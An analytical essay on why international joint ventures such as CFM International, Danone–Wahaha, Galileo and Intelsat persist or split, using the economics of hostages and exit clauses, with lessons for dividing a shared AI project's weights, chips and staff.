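CFM International makes jet engines for airliners. The American company General Electric (GE) and the French company Safran, whose engine business was formerly called Snecma, each own half of it. They founded it in 1974 and have agreed to continue it until 2050 (GE Aerospace, 2021). Neither has bought the other out, and neither makes a whole CFM engine by itself. One explanation for its long life is that the partners hold mutual hostages, things of value that each would lose if it broke the deal.

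### Why neither company built the engine alone

In the early 1970s another American company, Pratt & Whitney, dominated the market for airliner engines. Snecma, which belonged to the French state, wanted to make a new engine for short- and medium-range airliners, but it had mostly built military engines and needed a partner with commercial experience. *'Bowled Over With A Feather'* (Kennedy, 2019), a history written for GE, recounts that Snecma had little success in talks with Rolls-Royce and Pratt & Whitney before it surprised GE with a proposal in 1970. Snecma already made parts for one of GE's larger engines in return for a share of the revenue.

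GE had its own reasons to share the work. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for International Economic Affairs (Flanigan)*, a 1973 briefing for President Nixon, put the cost of developing the engine at about $350 million. Neither GE nor Pratt & Whitney seemed willing to spend that much of its own money on such a slow payoff, and Congress showed too little interest in funding an all-American engine. Both companies also thought they needed foreign partners to secure sales abroad. If they stayed out, European manufacturers might form their own consortium. GE and Snecma therefore both had poor alternatives when they made their deal.

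### The American government's conditions

GE contributed the engine's core, which compresses the air, burns the fuel and contains the turbine that drives the compressor. GE had developed it for the B-1 bomber, largely with public money, and in 1972 the American government refused to let GE export it to France. As a compromise, GE then offered to send no cores until late 1974, take charge of assembling the engine, and do the most sensitive testing in the United States.

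The Defense Department still wanted better physical protection for the technology, and more money. The government had spent about $100 million on the part of the core that the new engine would use. GE offered a royalty of $20,000 per engine, which it expected to bring in about $80 million, implying sales of 4,000 engines. The department wanted $100 million, half of it before GE and Snecma sold any engines.

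Nixon discussed the engine with the French president, Georges Pompidou, at a summit in Iceland in 1973 and approved the licence on GE's terms. He required France to sign an agreement to protect the technology and to give an assurance that it would not seek new European tariffs on American aircraft.

At first GE built the cores in the United States and shipped them to Snecma's factory, where they went into a locked room that even Snecma's president could not enter. Inside the room, GE employees attached the French parts to the core before the engine came out for finishing. Snecma could sell engines containing the core without learning how to make one.

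### Separate parts and shared revenue

The partners still divide the engine in much the same way. GE makes the core, while Safran makes the large fan at the front and the low-pressure turbine that drives it. Each has its own assembly line, GE's in Ohio and Safran's near Paris. CFM coordinates the work, sells the engines and deals with customers, but it needs both parents' approval for major decisions such as developing a new version. Each parent appoints half the board, so neither can outvote the other.

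According to Kennedy, the parents split CFM's revenue equally, but each keeps its own profits. Suppose an engine sells for 100, so each parent receives 50. If GE's parts cost 40 and Safran's cost 42, GE earns 10 and Safran earns 8. If Safran cuts its costs by 4, it keeps the whole saving, whereas it would keep only 2 if the partners pooled their profits. The partners also have less reason to argue over each other's accounts, because their shares of the revenue don't depend on what either spends.

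The drawback is that a partner may neglect an improvement that would benefit both. If Safran could spend 10 on a better fan that raised revenue by 16, it would receive only 8 of the increase, so it would make the improvement only if GE paid part of the cost.

### What a hostage does

Partners need a promise whenever their agreement leaves one of them a reason to cheat. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gave the example of a kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but once free he has no reason to keep his word. Schelling suggested that the prisoner could confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked. Schelling noted that people once exchanged hostages for the same purpose.

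Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to business. He argued that a firm can make its commitment to an exchange credible through irreversible, specialised investments, because they give it something to lose. In his account, the hostage should match the investment it protects.

Suppose a supplier charges 70 for an order. It must spend 30 on special tools before it can start, then another 40 to make the goods. The buyer will learn what the goods are worth to it only after the supplier has bought the tools. By then, cancelling saves only 40, so the order should go ahead if the goods are worth more than that. But a buyer that can cancel freely will cancel whenever the goods are worth less than 70, leaving the supplier with useless tools.

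If the buyer first pledges something worth 30 that it forfeits if it cancels, it will cancel only when the goods are worth less than 40. If the forfeited pledge goes to the supplier, the supplier also recovers the cost of its tools. A smaller pledge would leave the supplier exposed to a loss. A pledge of 50 would be too large, because the buyer would then accept goods that cost 40 to make but are worth only 25 to it.

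A hostage that is valuable to its holder gives the holder a reason to end the venture and keep the hostage. Suppose one partner deposits 30 in cash with the other, and the holder expects to earn only 25 from the rest of the venture. The holder would gain 5 by provoking a quarrel and keeping the deposit. Williamson gives the example of a king who loves two daughters equally and should send the less beautiful one as a hostage, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. Tools worth 30 to their owner and almost nothing to anyone else also reduce this temptation, but they don't compensate the other partner if their owner leaves.

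Specific investments also avoid the problem that a threat to harm a hostage may not be believable if doing so would hurt the holder too. Tools that fit only the joint engine lose their value when the partnership ends, without anyone having to carry out a threat.

Schelling suggested dividing a large exchange into small ones as another way to make a promise safer. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to charity on condition that the other does, whoever gives first risks being cheated. If they take turns making small gifts, neither risks more than one gift at a time. GE shipped cores one by one, which had a similar effect. Snecma would always need another, so France had a continuing reason to respect the licence's conditions.

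### When a partner's options outgrow its hostage

Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, sets out a simple condition for a hostage to work. Let *R* be what a partner gets by keeping the agreement and *T* what it gets by breaking it, before counting the hostage. If the partner values the hostage at *K*, it will keep the agreement when

*K* > *T* − *R*.

Suppose a partner would gain 20 by leaving to sell its own engine, but would lose 30 in assets specific to the venture. It stays, because leaving would make it 10 worse off. Those assets act as a hostage. If the partner's technology then improves until it would gain 45 by leaving, it would be 15 better off outside the venture, so it leaves on the existing terms. Only a hostage worth more than 45 would have kept it in, so hostages must grow as the partners' outside options improve.

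A venture can survive even when a hostage has become too small to keep a partner from leaving. Suppose that partner would stay for a payment of 15. If its departure would cost the other partner 40, the other partner can offer 20, and both will do better than if they separated. If its departure would cost the other partner only 10, the other partner will not pay 15, and the venture ends.

Hostages also affect the terms while the partners stay together. Suppose a venture is worth 100 and each partner could earn 40 elsewhere, before counting the assets it would lose by leaving. If each would lose 20, both have an outside option of 20 and the equal-surplus formula gives each of them 50. If one would lose 30 and the other 10, their outside options are 10 and 30, and the split becomes 40 to 60. The partner that would lose more by leaving gets less, though it may have contributed more, so a partner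 may refuse to make a specific investment unless the other makes one too. Kennecott's arrangements with its lenders and customers did not solve this problem, because they increased what Chile would lose by seizing the mine without giving the two sides similar stakes.

Raub notes that hostages tend to be of limited value in practice. One likely reason is that a deal can fail when nobody is at fault. If a venture has a one-in-ten chance of collapsing, and each member would then lose a hostage worth 100, each loses 10 on average. A firm that otherwise expects to gain only 8 will not join.

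Another objection is that hostages can prevent useful exits. Suppose leaving would gain one partner 45 and cost the other 10, but the contract requires the leaver to pay the other a penalty of 50. The first partner will stay, although the two would gain a total of 35 by separating. Both would be better off if they agreed to reduce the penalty to, say, 25 and let the first partner leave. Governments could do the same with exit penalties in fighter programmes. But no agreement can restore the value of tools that fit only one engine. Schelling similarly distinguished between a commitment that would only transfer money, which the parties can renegotiate, and one that involves a real loss. The hostages that bind partners most reliably are therefore the hardest to release when circumstances change.

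### Why CFM has lasted

Hostages did little to hold CFM together in its first years. According to a sponsored FlightGlobal history for the venture's fiftieth anniversary, CFM had no aircraft for its engine for most of the 1970s, and by 1979 the parents were weeks from shelving it. The tools and designs were worth little without buyers for the engine, so neither parent had much to lose by giving up. Three American airlines then chose the engine for their older DC-8s, and the United States Air Force chose it for its tankers. In 1980 Boeing agreed to use it on a new version of the 737.

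The partners had much more to lose once airlines were flying thousands of their engines. An engine can stay in service for decades, and it needs repairs and spare parts throughout. In GE Aerospace's *Form 10-K* (2026), services account for 75% of the 2025 revenue of the division that makes commercial engines. Every CFM engine contains parts from both companies, so a split would put at least some of this later income at risk for both. By 2021 CFM had delivered more than 35,000 engines, while GE's royalty estimate had implied 4,000. The income at risk served as a hostage that grew with sales, so the partners didn't have to set its size in 1973, when nobody could have known how large it should be.

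In the same filing, GE warns investors that it may be unable to leave joint ventures on acceptable terms, or without making concessions to its partners. This confirms that GE regards the difficulty of leaving as a real constraint, but the warning covers all its ventures and does not show how difficult it would be to leave CFM.

The partners have also extended their agreement long before it was due to expire. According to FlightGlobal, they had agreed by about 2000 to continue until at least 2013, and in 2008, when they launched the LEAP engine, they extended the agreement to 2040. The extension to 2050 came with a research programme for LEAP's successor. A partner tempted to cheat therefore always had many years of joint business to lose. The extensions may be as much a result of the partners' good relations as a cause, since companies that expected to quarrel would have been unlikely to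 sign them.

Commercial success alone cannot explain why GE and Safran stayed together. Verizon Wireless was also very successful, but Verizon, which already managed the entire business and could run it alone, bought out Vodafone. If GE bought Safran's half of CFM, it would still have to get the fans and low-pressure turbines from Safran or learn to make them. The friendship between the two companies' leaders in the 1970s, which Kennedy emphasises, may have helped CFM through its early troubles, but it does not explain why their successors stayed together.

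GE and Safran own CFM equally, but they may not need each other equally. Safran earned half of its 2025 revenue from propulsion, but this includes engines for helicopters and military aircraft. GE earned about 73% of its revenue from its commercial engine division, which also makes engines for larger airliners. Both companies would lose a great deal if CFM ended, but these figures don't show how much.

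### Evidence from other partnerships

GE and Snecma depended on each other outside CFM too, but they also competed. Norris and Sedbon reported that Snecma kept a 25% stake in developing a version of the GE90, a much larger GE engine, while joining Pratt & Whitney Canada to study a regional-jet engine that put Snecma in direct competition with GE.

Kogut's 1989 study of manufacturing ventures in the United States estimated how rivalry between the parents, and other agreements between them, affected the risk that a venture would end. Rivalry tended to make ventures less stable, but reciprocal ties could offset this effect. One explanation is that a firm that cheats in one venture risks retaliation in the others. But firms that trust each other are also likely to sign more agreements, so the ties may partly be a sign of a good relationship.

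Studies of specific investments have the same weakness. Parkhe (1993), in *Strategic Alliance Structuring*, gathered data on 111 alliances and found that firms were less likely to suspect their partners of opportunism when the alliance involved investments that could not be recovered. Anderson and Weitz (1992), in *The Use of Pledges to Build and Sustain Commitment in Distribution Channels*, questioned both sides of 378 manufacturer-distributor pairs and found that specific investments strengthened a firm's own commitment and its partner's belief in that commitment. These results fit Williamson's theory, but they rest largely on what managers reported about their relationships. They do not show how large an outside offer would have to be to draw a partner away despite the investments, which is what matters most when a partner's own abilities are growing.

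### What separate work protects, and what it costs

Each partner makes different parts, so it can contribute its best technology without teaching the other how to produce it. The partners therefore stay dependent on each other and have much less reason to enter a learning race. In Hamel's terms, this division of work limits their openness without requiring them to withhold anything the joint engine needs.

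But separate work requires more coordination. The parts must fit together even though neither team sees everything the other does, and a change on one side may force a change on the other. *CFM56 Turbofan Engines*, a paper on how GE and Snecma managed the engineering, treats interface control, communication and security as tasks in their own right. The partners also pay for two assembly lines. Sometimes the original division of work was inefficient. Snecma was at first responsible for the gearbox, but the partners moved it to GE when they saw that GE could assemble it more easily with its other parts.

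The protection also weakens with time. The National Academies, which advise the American government, observed that know-how spreads quickly in the aircraft industry through sales, patents, publications and competing research, so no firm can expect to keep a technical lead indefinitely. Safran now describes itself as a complete engine maker. A partner can also deliberately reduce its exposure, for example by designing its tools to work on another engine. If CFM depended only on each company's ignorance of the other's work, it should have become less stable as both learned more.

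GE and Safran have begun to work more closely. A joint team of their engineers leads the research programme they announced in 2021, which includes fan blades, heat-resistant materials and a new engine layout. The companies may be willing to share more because both now have so much to lose by leaving, though they may have had little choice because the new engine is so difficult to develop.

A shared AI project could imitate parts of this arrangement. One member might supply chips and another training methods, or members such as a Gulf state and the United States might build data centres on each other's territory. But an engine maker needs new parts from its partner for every engine it sells, whereas a member with a full copy of the model weights could run the model without the others. To stay dependent on each other, the members would have to keep the weights where no member could copy them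 alone, or make each new model depend on contributions that no member could replace.

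## Danone–Wahaha and Galileo: who keeps what was built together

If GE and Safran ended CFM, each could at least keep the parts of the engine it makes. Many joint projects also own things that cannot be divided, such as a brand or a network of satellites. When the French food company Danone left its Chinese drinks venture in 2009, it received €300 million and gave up the brand. When Britain left the European Union, it lost its role in Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, and apparently got back none of the roughly £1 billion it had paid.

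### The fight over the Wahaha brand

Danone formed its venture in 1996 with the Wahaha Group, which then belonged to the city of Hangzhou. The law firm Harris Sliwoski recounts that Wahaha held 49% and a Singapore company held 51%. Danone and a Hong Kong investor each owned half of the Singapore company, so Wahaha saw itself as the largest partner. In 1998 Danone bought out the Hong Kong investor, which gave it 51% of the venture. Wahaha's chairman, Zong Qinghou, felt that Danone had misled him from the start.

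Wahaha contributed only its brand to the venture, appraised at 100 million yuan. The Singapore company contributed 500 million yuan in cash. China's trademark office refused to approve the brand's transfer because it regarded the brand as state property. In 1999 the partners replaced the transfer with an exclusive licence. They feared that the office would reject this too, so they registered only a shortened version, and the venture's right to the brand depended on an agreement that the authorities had never seen in full.

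Wahaha later became a private company under Zong's control. He also ran the joint venture, and from 2000 he set up other companies that sold the same drinks under the same brand, reportedly through the same sales staff. By April 2007 there were 61 of them, with total profits of 1.5 billion yuan, according to *Danone v. Wahaha* (Bu, 2011). These companies, built with the venture's brand and distribution network, gave Zong a better outside option.

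Danone tried to renegotiate before it went to court. It asked for 51% of the parallel companies. FoodBev reports that Zong agreed in 2006 to a price of almost €400 million but then changed his mind. Even if he had sold, Danone would have had little protection against a second set of parallel companies, since Zong would still have managed everything.

In May 2007 Danone began arbitration in Stockholm, as the contract required, and claimed up to €890 million. Wahaha asked arbitrators in Hangzhou to rule on the brand and won in December 2007, according to DairyReporter's *Court rules against Danone in Wahaha battle* (2007). SHINE's *Danone, Wahaha split* counts at least 25 cases that the partners eventually fought in five countries. Wahaha boasted of a 21–0 court record in a PR Newswire press release, *Wahaha Reviews 21-0 Whitewash Against Danone*, though DairyReporter notes that Danone had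 managed to freeze the assets of some offshore companies.

On 30 September 2009, the Stockholm tribunal found that Zong had broken his promises on competition and confidentiality. It ordered him to stop using the brand outside the venture and to transfer it to the venture. It did not uphold Danone's claim of fraud. The same day, the partners announced a settlement under which Danone sold its 51% stake to Wahaha for €300 million and both sides dropped their cases.

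Danone sold despite its victory because the award was worth little without Zong's cooperation. Bu points out that Danone would have had to enforce it through a court in Hangzhou, where both Wahaha and the venture were based. The prices also show how far Danone's position had weakened. Danone had been willing to pay almost €400 million for 51% of the parallel companies, which values them at about €780 million. The settlement valued the original venture, which had sales of €1 billion in 2006, at less than €600 million. The comparison is rough, because the second price came after a financial crisis and also bought an end to the lawsuits. The venture was not a financial disaster for Danone, which sold its stake for about $450 million. Bu puts its initial investment at $45 million, though that may not include everything it invested.

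### Britain's exit from Galileo

Galileo is Europe's counterpart to the American GPS. Britain had put about £1 billion into it by 2018, according to Protothema's *UK won't be involved in Europe's Galileo satellite navigation program* (2018), or roughly 11% of the programme's €10 billion cost. A British firm, Surrey Satellite Technology, assembled navigation payloads, which generate the satellites' signals. But Britain had no stake to sell when it left the EU, because the EU owns the system (ESA, *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions*).

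Britain began to lose work before it left the EU. In June 2018 the other 27 members voted to go ahead with the next round of contracts, for which British firms could not bid. The EU also said it would deny Britain Galileo's encrypted signal for governments, citing legal limits on sharing sensitive security information with a non-member, as AFP reported in *UK says shut out of EU's Galileo sat-nav* (2018). Under the trade agreement of December 2020, Britain cannot use Galileo for defence or critical infrastructure, or take part in its development, as Mikalef explains in *EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement*.

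Britain kept mostly what anyone can use. British phones still receive the open signal, and British firms can build products that rely on it. Their EU subsidiaries may also bid for future work, according to the UK government's *UK involvement in the EU Space Programme*. In 2018 the British government argued that if it lost access, the two sides should discuss its past contribution. Newspapers reported that it might claim £1 billion, but it does not appear to have received anything.

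Britain considered building its own system, but in September 2020 the government said it would look for "new and alternative ways" to provide navigation. Some observers quoted by eoPortal took this as a sign that it was giving up. By then, ministers had approved about £500 million for a stake in the satellite operator OneWeb, according to The New World's *UK to begin process of purchasing sat-nav system*, although OneWeb had designed its satellites for internet access. The government's *UK Space Strategy*, published in September 2026, still has a chapter on building resilient navigation and timing.

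Galileo shows how weak a departing member can be if it has paid for something it does not own. Wahaha had to buy Danone's shares to end their dispute, but the EU already owned the satellites and could carry on without Britain. Britain had also paid in advance, since the encrypted service was still only approaching its initial operating stage in July 2026 (Mitchell 2026, *Euspa Reshapes Its Structure For Round-the-clock Government Services*). The case does not test whether growing members break up projects, because Britain left for reasons other than having outgrown Galileo.

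### What a contract can settle in advance

Contracts usually distinguish background intellectual property, which a partner owned before the venture or developed outside it, from what the partners create together. Each partner normally keeps its background property and licenses it to the venture. Joint creations may belong to the venture, to both partners, or to whichever partner works in the relevant field.

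This division can leave a partner with rights it cannot use. Suppose one partner brings a patented battery and the two jointly design a car around it. If they separate and share the design, the other partner still needs a licence for the battery to build the car. The contract therefore has to state which licences survive an exit, for what uses, and whether they cover later improvements. France and Germany face similar questions over the design work on their abandoned fighter.

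Joint ownership alone does not settle these questions, because national laws differ. Unless the contract provides otherwise, an American co-owner of a patent can license it to anyone without asking the other owner or sharing the income, while a British co-owner needs the other's consent. Partners from two countries may therefore understand joint ownership differently.

Staff and data need separate terms. Partners often agree not to recruit each other's employees for a year or two, and to return or delete each other's confidential data. If one partner is to buy the business, the contract may leave the price to appraisers, for example one appointed by each side and a third who decides if their figures are far apart. The appraisers' instructions can matter as much as who they are. A 40% stake in a venture worth 100 is worth 40 as a proportional share, but only 30 if the appraisers deduct a quarter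 because a minority owner has no control.

### Why equal shares are easier to divide

Economists have asked whether partners could reach the right division without an appraiser. Private information again makes this difficult, because a seller has reason to overstate what the business is worth to it, and a buyer has reason to understate it. An owner who values an asset at 60 may hold out for 75, and a buyer who values it at 70 then walks away, though both would have gained from a sale at any price between 60 and 70.

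*Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) showed that shared ownership can remove this obstacle. A partner that owns half does not know whether it will end up buying or selling, so it may have to buy at a high price if it overstates what the business is worth to it, or sell at a low price if it understates it. In the paper's model, partners with equal shares can always arrange for the one who values the business most to get it, and each partner expects to do at least as well as it would by keeping its share. No procedure can guarantee this if one person owns everything.

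The shares need not be exactly equal. If two partners own fractions *r*₁ and *r*₂, and each one's valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range, the condition is

*r*₁² + *r*₂² ≤ 2/3.

This holds as long as the larger partner owns no more than about 79%. Danone's 51% was well within the limit.

Cramton and colleagues also designed an auction that achieves the result. Two equal partners submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder gets the whole business and pays the other the difference. If valuations range from 0 to 100, a partner with valuation *v* should bid *v*²/200. Partners who value the business at 80 and 60 would bid 32 and 18, and the first would pay the second 14.

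The second partner valued its half at 30, so it ends up with less than it started with. It agreed to take part because, before anyone opened the bids, it could expect to end up with about 35 on average. A government might still refuse the result, as it might refuse to honour a fixed-price option.

Partners can do even better if they commit before they know their own valuations. *The fiscal limits of efficient trade* (2026) proves that an efficient division is then possible without outside subsidy, whatever their initial shares. This is a good argument for agreeing on exit terms at the start. But the proof, like the earlier result for equal shares, assumes that every partner is equally likely to have any given valuation. If one member of a project has grown much more capable than the others, everyone may know that it is the likely buyer, and an efficient division is then no longer guaranteed.

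### One price to buy or sell

A shoot-out, in which one partner names a price for a half share and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price, is much simpler than an auction. If a venture is worth 100 to both partners, the proposer should name 50. At 40, the other partner would buy the proposer's half for 10 less than it is worth, and at 60 it would sell its own half for 10 more than it is worth.

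The clause is less reliable when the partners value the venture differently. Suppose the proposer values the whole at 80 and knows only that the other partner's valuation is between 0 and 100. The proposer will probably be the buyer, so its best choice is a low price, 32.5 for a half. If the other partner values the whole at 70, a half is worth 35 to it, so it buys, and the venture goes to the partner that values it less.

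A partner's lack of money is a more serious weakness. Suppose again that the venture is worth 100 to both partners, but one has no cash and cannot borrow. The other proposes a price of 30 for a half. The partner without cash would gain 20 by buying at that price, but it cannot pay, so it has to sell its half, worth 50, for 30. The proposer gains the 20 instead. It could have named an even lower price, as long as its partner could not raise that much. If the partner could find 30 in time, it would buy the proposer's half and the proposer would lose 20.

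Brooks, Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?*, warn of such predatory offers and suggest giving the other partner enough time to raise money. Practitioners consider 30 to 60 days reasonable, but that would be far too short for a state whose parliament had to approve billions for a share of an AI project.

Greater ability gives the proposer a similar advantage. Suppose the venture is worth 100 under joint ownership or to the weaker partner alone, but 140 to the stronger partner alone. If the stronger partner names a price of 50 for a half, the weaker ends up with 50 whether it buys or sells. If it sells, the stronger partner ends up with 90 and keeps the whole gain of 40. A price of 70 would have split the gain equally. Brooks and colleagues show that a partner that is both more able and better informed will want to use the clause, so shoot-outs are least suitable when one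 member has become more capable than the other.

Equally able partners tend to avoid triggering shoot-out clauses. Brooks and colleagues cite a survey of American real-estate investment trusts in which all 33 respondents used these clauses, but 82% said they rarely or never triggered them. This may be because the proposer can gain more from an ordinary offer. If a venture worth 150 under joint ownership would be worth 250 to a single owner, the fair shoot-out price of 125 for a half splits the gain of 100 equally. A proposer who instead offered slightly more than 75 for the partner's half would keep almost all of the gain if the partner accepted.

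They tested this on 116 students, paired as co-owners of imaginary businesses. Even when both partners knew what the business was worth, more than 90% of proposers made an ordinary offer to buy or sell, and 15% of the pairs failed to agree. When the proposer did not know that the business was valuable but the other partner did, 51% failed. A shoot-out offer could not have failed, because its recipient had to either buy or sell. The students played for small sums and could make only one offer per round, so real partners, who can improve a rejected offer, might fail less often.

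A clause that nobody triggers may still be useful. In *Interview with Professors Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier on Shotguns and Deadlocks* (Mahler, 2013), Spier argues that it discourages extravagant demands, because either side could use it instead. In *Shotguns and Deadlocks*, Landeo and Spier (2013) found in another experiment that the outcome was fair only if the better-informed owner had to name the price. Their analysis assumes that both owners can afford to buy. In an AI project, the member that runs the training would know most about the model's value, but it might also be the richest, so making it name the price would not protect a poorer member.

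### Dividing an AI project

Model weights differ from a brand or a satellite because each member can leave with a complete copy. Whether this makes division easier depends on whether the members compete. Suppose a model would earn 100 for a single owner, but only 35 for each of two owners selling to the same customers. One member could pay the other 50 to give up its copy, and both would be better off. But the buyer could not check that the other had deleted every copy, so it might not pay, and together they would earn 30 less than a single owner would. If the members served separate markets and could earn 60 each, they would have no reason to dispute who keeps the model, and both should keep it.

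Copies also create a security problem that outlasts the partnership. If each site that stores the weights has a 5% chance of a theft each year, and the risks are independent, a second site raises the yearly chance of at least one theft to almost 10%. A theft from either site would hurt all the former partners, yet the member that left might no longer accept the others' inspections or security rules. An exit agreement therefore needs to cover how each member protects its copy and whether it may pass the weights to anyone else.

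A departing member's copy also becomes outdated as the project trains better models. The member might want later versions in return for what it has already paid, but the remaining members would be paying for the new training. The two sides could agree on a limited period of updates, much as Microsoft and OpenAI had to settle Microsoft's rights to later models in their licence. They would also have to decide who owns a model that the leaver develops from the shared one. The leaver could train a new model on the shared model's answers without copying any weights, which would make it hard to tell how much of the new model came from the joint work.

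Chips are easier to divide. Two members can split 10,000 chips into groups of 6,000 and 4,000, or sell them all and share the money. Splitting the chips may reduce their value, because connected chips can train a larger model than either group could alone. In that case, one member could buy the other's share of the data centre, with a shoot-out to set the price if both could afford it.

No contract can assign researchers to a member. It can stop the members from recruiting each other's staff for a time, but people can resign, and some places, including California, generally refuse to enforce agreements that bar employees from working for a competitor. Staff may also have chosen a side long before the break. Harris Sliwoski notes that the Wahaha venture's employees saw themselves as working for Zong, regardless of who owned the shares. The member that employs the researchers and manages them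 every day would probably keep most of them, along with the methods they know.

A member that leaves can take back the training data it supplied, such as a country's hospital records, but deleting the data does not remove what the model has learned from it. The member would therefore have to negotiate beforehand for a payment or for lasting access to the model.

The members' bargaining positions when one of them left would depend heavily on where they kept the weights. If every member held a copy, those who stayed would have to trust the leaver with its copy. If the project held the only copy and members used it remotely, the others could cut off a leaver, as the EU cut Britain off from Galileo's encrypted signal. The members could give a neutral party an encrypted copy to release under agreed conditions, but the leaver would still need enough compute of its own to run it.

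## Intelsat: a satellite consortium whose members caught up with its leader

The Intelsat consortium ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Its members could build their own satellites without leaving, so they faced a less stark choice than Britain, which lost its role in Galileo when it left the European Union. The United States held 61% of Intelsat when it began in 1964. Other members then learned to make satellites and rockets, and by the late 1990s the American share had fallen to roughly a fifth. The consortium lasted until 2001, when its members turned it into a private company.

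### Why other countries accepted American control

Fifteen countries signed the interim agreement on 20 August 1964, 11 of them with immediate legal effect, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010). Each member's quota, based on forecasts of its long-distance traffic, set its share of the cost, ownership and votes. In the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the quotas are 61% for the United States, 8.4% for Britain, 6.1% each for France and West Germany, and 30.5% for all the European countries together. Comsat, a private company set up under a 1962 American law, held the American quota and managed the system.

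With 61% of the votes, the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Important matters, such as budgets and the type of satellite, needed its votes plus another 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so the Europeans could block such a decision by all voting together. But if the committee had not made certain decisions about the first satellites within 60 days, the requirement fell from 12.5 points to 8.5, which those three countries could supply. Newcomers could receive at most 17% of the quotas, so their arrival could not reduce the American quota below about 50.6%.

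The other members accepted these terms because they had poor alternatives. A network needed satellites, rockets and traffic, and among the members only the United States could supply all three. Pelton (2025), a former official of both Comsat and Intelsat, writes that American aerospace companies already had the engineers, test laboratories and clean rooms for the work. From the late 1960s to the 1980s, Intelsat bought its satellites from such companies.

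Membership was also cheap and easy to leave. The members expected the system to cost $200 million, of which Britain would pay $16.8 million and Ireland $0.7 million. If costs rose, a member could decline to pay more, though its quota could then shrink. Any member could withdraw on three months' notice. The terms were explicitly temporary. A committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference. But the interim agreement would stay in force until the members replaced it, so if the talks failed, the United States would keep the position it had won in 1964.

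### The new terms of 1971

By the time of the talks, Europeans complained mainly about contracts. The agreement called for spreading work among the members in proportion to their quotas, but only when bids were equal in quality, price and timing, and American bids were usually better. By the early 1970s the United States supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital, and American companies received 92% of its spending.

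They also learned little they could use elsewhere. Any member could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only to make equipment for Intelsat. This rule let the partners share technology but limited each one's private gain from it, so they had less reason to enter a learning race.

American officials worried that dissatisfied members would build a competing system. In 1965 President Johnson told government agencies not to give other countries help that would significantly encourage their own communications satellites. By 1966 Edward Welsh, who worked for the president's space council, was predicting that the global system would break up unless the United States brought regional systems into it. Johnson relaxed the restriction slightly in 1967.

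The conference opened in 1969. Members signed the permanent agreement in August 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) contains the new terms.

| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Quotas based on forecast traffic | Based on actual use |
| Largest member's votes | Equal to its quota | At most 40% |
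| Important decisions | Largest member's votes plus 12.5 points | Two-thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or all governors but three |
| Management | Comsat | Comsat for up to six years, under an international director general from the end of 1976 at the latest |
| Members' separate systems | No procedure | Consultation, then a recommendation |

Suppose one of 20 governors on the new board represented a member with 52% of the shares. The cap would cut that member's vote to 40%, and each of the other 19 governors would gain about 0.6 percentage points. The member could no longer pass anything alone. It could still prevent a two-thirds majority, but 17 governors could overrule it, so it would need three allies to block a decision.

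The United States conceded this before any other member could launch a communications satellite into the high orbit that Intelsat used. Europe's planned rocket, Europa II, failed in November 1971, three months after the signing. The concessions therefore seem to reflect what American officials expected Europe to be capable of later, and their wish to keep as many countries as possible in one system, rather than what Europe could do alone at the time.

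### Symphonie and the rule on separate systems

The agreement allowed members to build their own international satellites, but they had to consult Intelsat's assembly, in which each country had one vote. The assembly then had six months to judge whether the new satellites would interfere with Intelsat's, cause the consortium "significant economic harm" or hinder direct links between members, but it could only make a recommendation. For domestic satellites, Intelsat considered only technical interference, and satellites used solely for national security were exempt.

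In practice, a member needed a rocket to use this freedom. France and Germany had been developing two satellites called Symphonie since 1967, and Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* describes them as originally intended to compete with Intelsat. In 1968 the project's directors asked NASA to launch them. NASA agreed, for a fee, if both sides accepted that the satellites were experimental. The directors took this to mean that the United States would not launch a European system that carried paying traffic.

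American diplomats then changed their position on what vote a European satellite would need in the assembly. In October 1970 Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, promised to launch European satellites unless Intelsat made a negative finding. The Europeans understood this to mean that two-thirds of the members would have to oppose the satellites. In February 1971 Johnson wrote that two-thirds would have to support them. If all 77 members voted, a European system would have needed 26 supporters on the first reading and 52 on the second. Comsat and the American aerospace industry had pressed for the change. The United States had given up its veto in Intelsat but still controlled the launches. It said it would treat the assembly's result as binding when it decided whether to launch, although the agreement called the result a recommendation.

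European governments responded by agreeing to prefer a European rocket as long as it cost no more than 125% of a foreign one. If the United States refused a launch, they would pay whatever a European rocket cost to develop and build.

European governments decided to build Ariane in July 1973. André Lebeau, a former president of the French space agency, later said that Europe would never have agreed to the rocket if the United States had sold the Symphonie launches without conditions. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* reports that Hubert Curien, who also headed the agency, said Symphonie had helped bring about the decision. Both were French officials with reason to stress the need for a European rocket. A chapter in *Beyond the Ionosphere* (ed. Butrica, 1997) treats the American policy as one of several causes. France had wanted its own rocket anyway, while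 Germany and Britain agreed partly because the same deal funded a space laboratory and a maritime satellite they wanted.

The two Symphonie satellites flew on American rockets in December 1974 and August 1975, under a contract that barred commercial use. The United States protected Intelsat this way, but it also gave Europe a reason to end its dependence on American launches. A member of a shared AI project could be in the same position if it had the right to train its own models but needed another member's chips to do so.

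### Competitors and privatisation

Regional systems soon operated alongside Intelsat. Arab states founded Arabsat in 1976, and European telephone authorities founded Eutelsat in 1977. Their members stayed in Intelsat, which still carried their traffic to other continents.

Private competition came from the United States. In 1984 President Reagan decided that privately owned international satellite systems were in the national interest, though the government at first kept them out of the public telephone network, Intelsat's main business. One of the new companies, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite in June 1988 on the first Ariane 4, according to Arianespace (2005). Intelsat was already using Ariane rockets by then. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Satellite-Orbiter Falters and Is Destroyed* reported the loss of one carrying a $55 million Intelsat satellite in 1986. Europe had built Ariane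 partly to escape American control of launches, and the rocket now carried satellites for both Intelsat and an American competitor.
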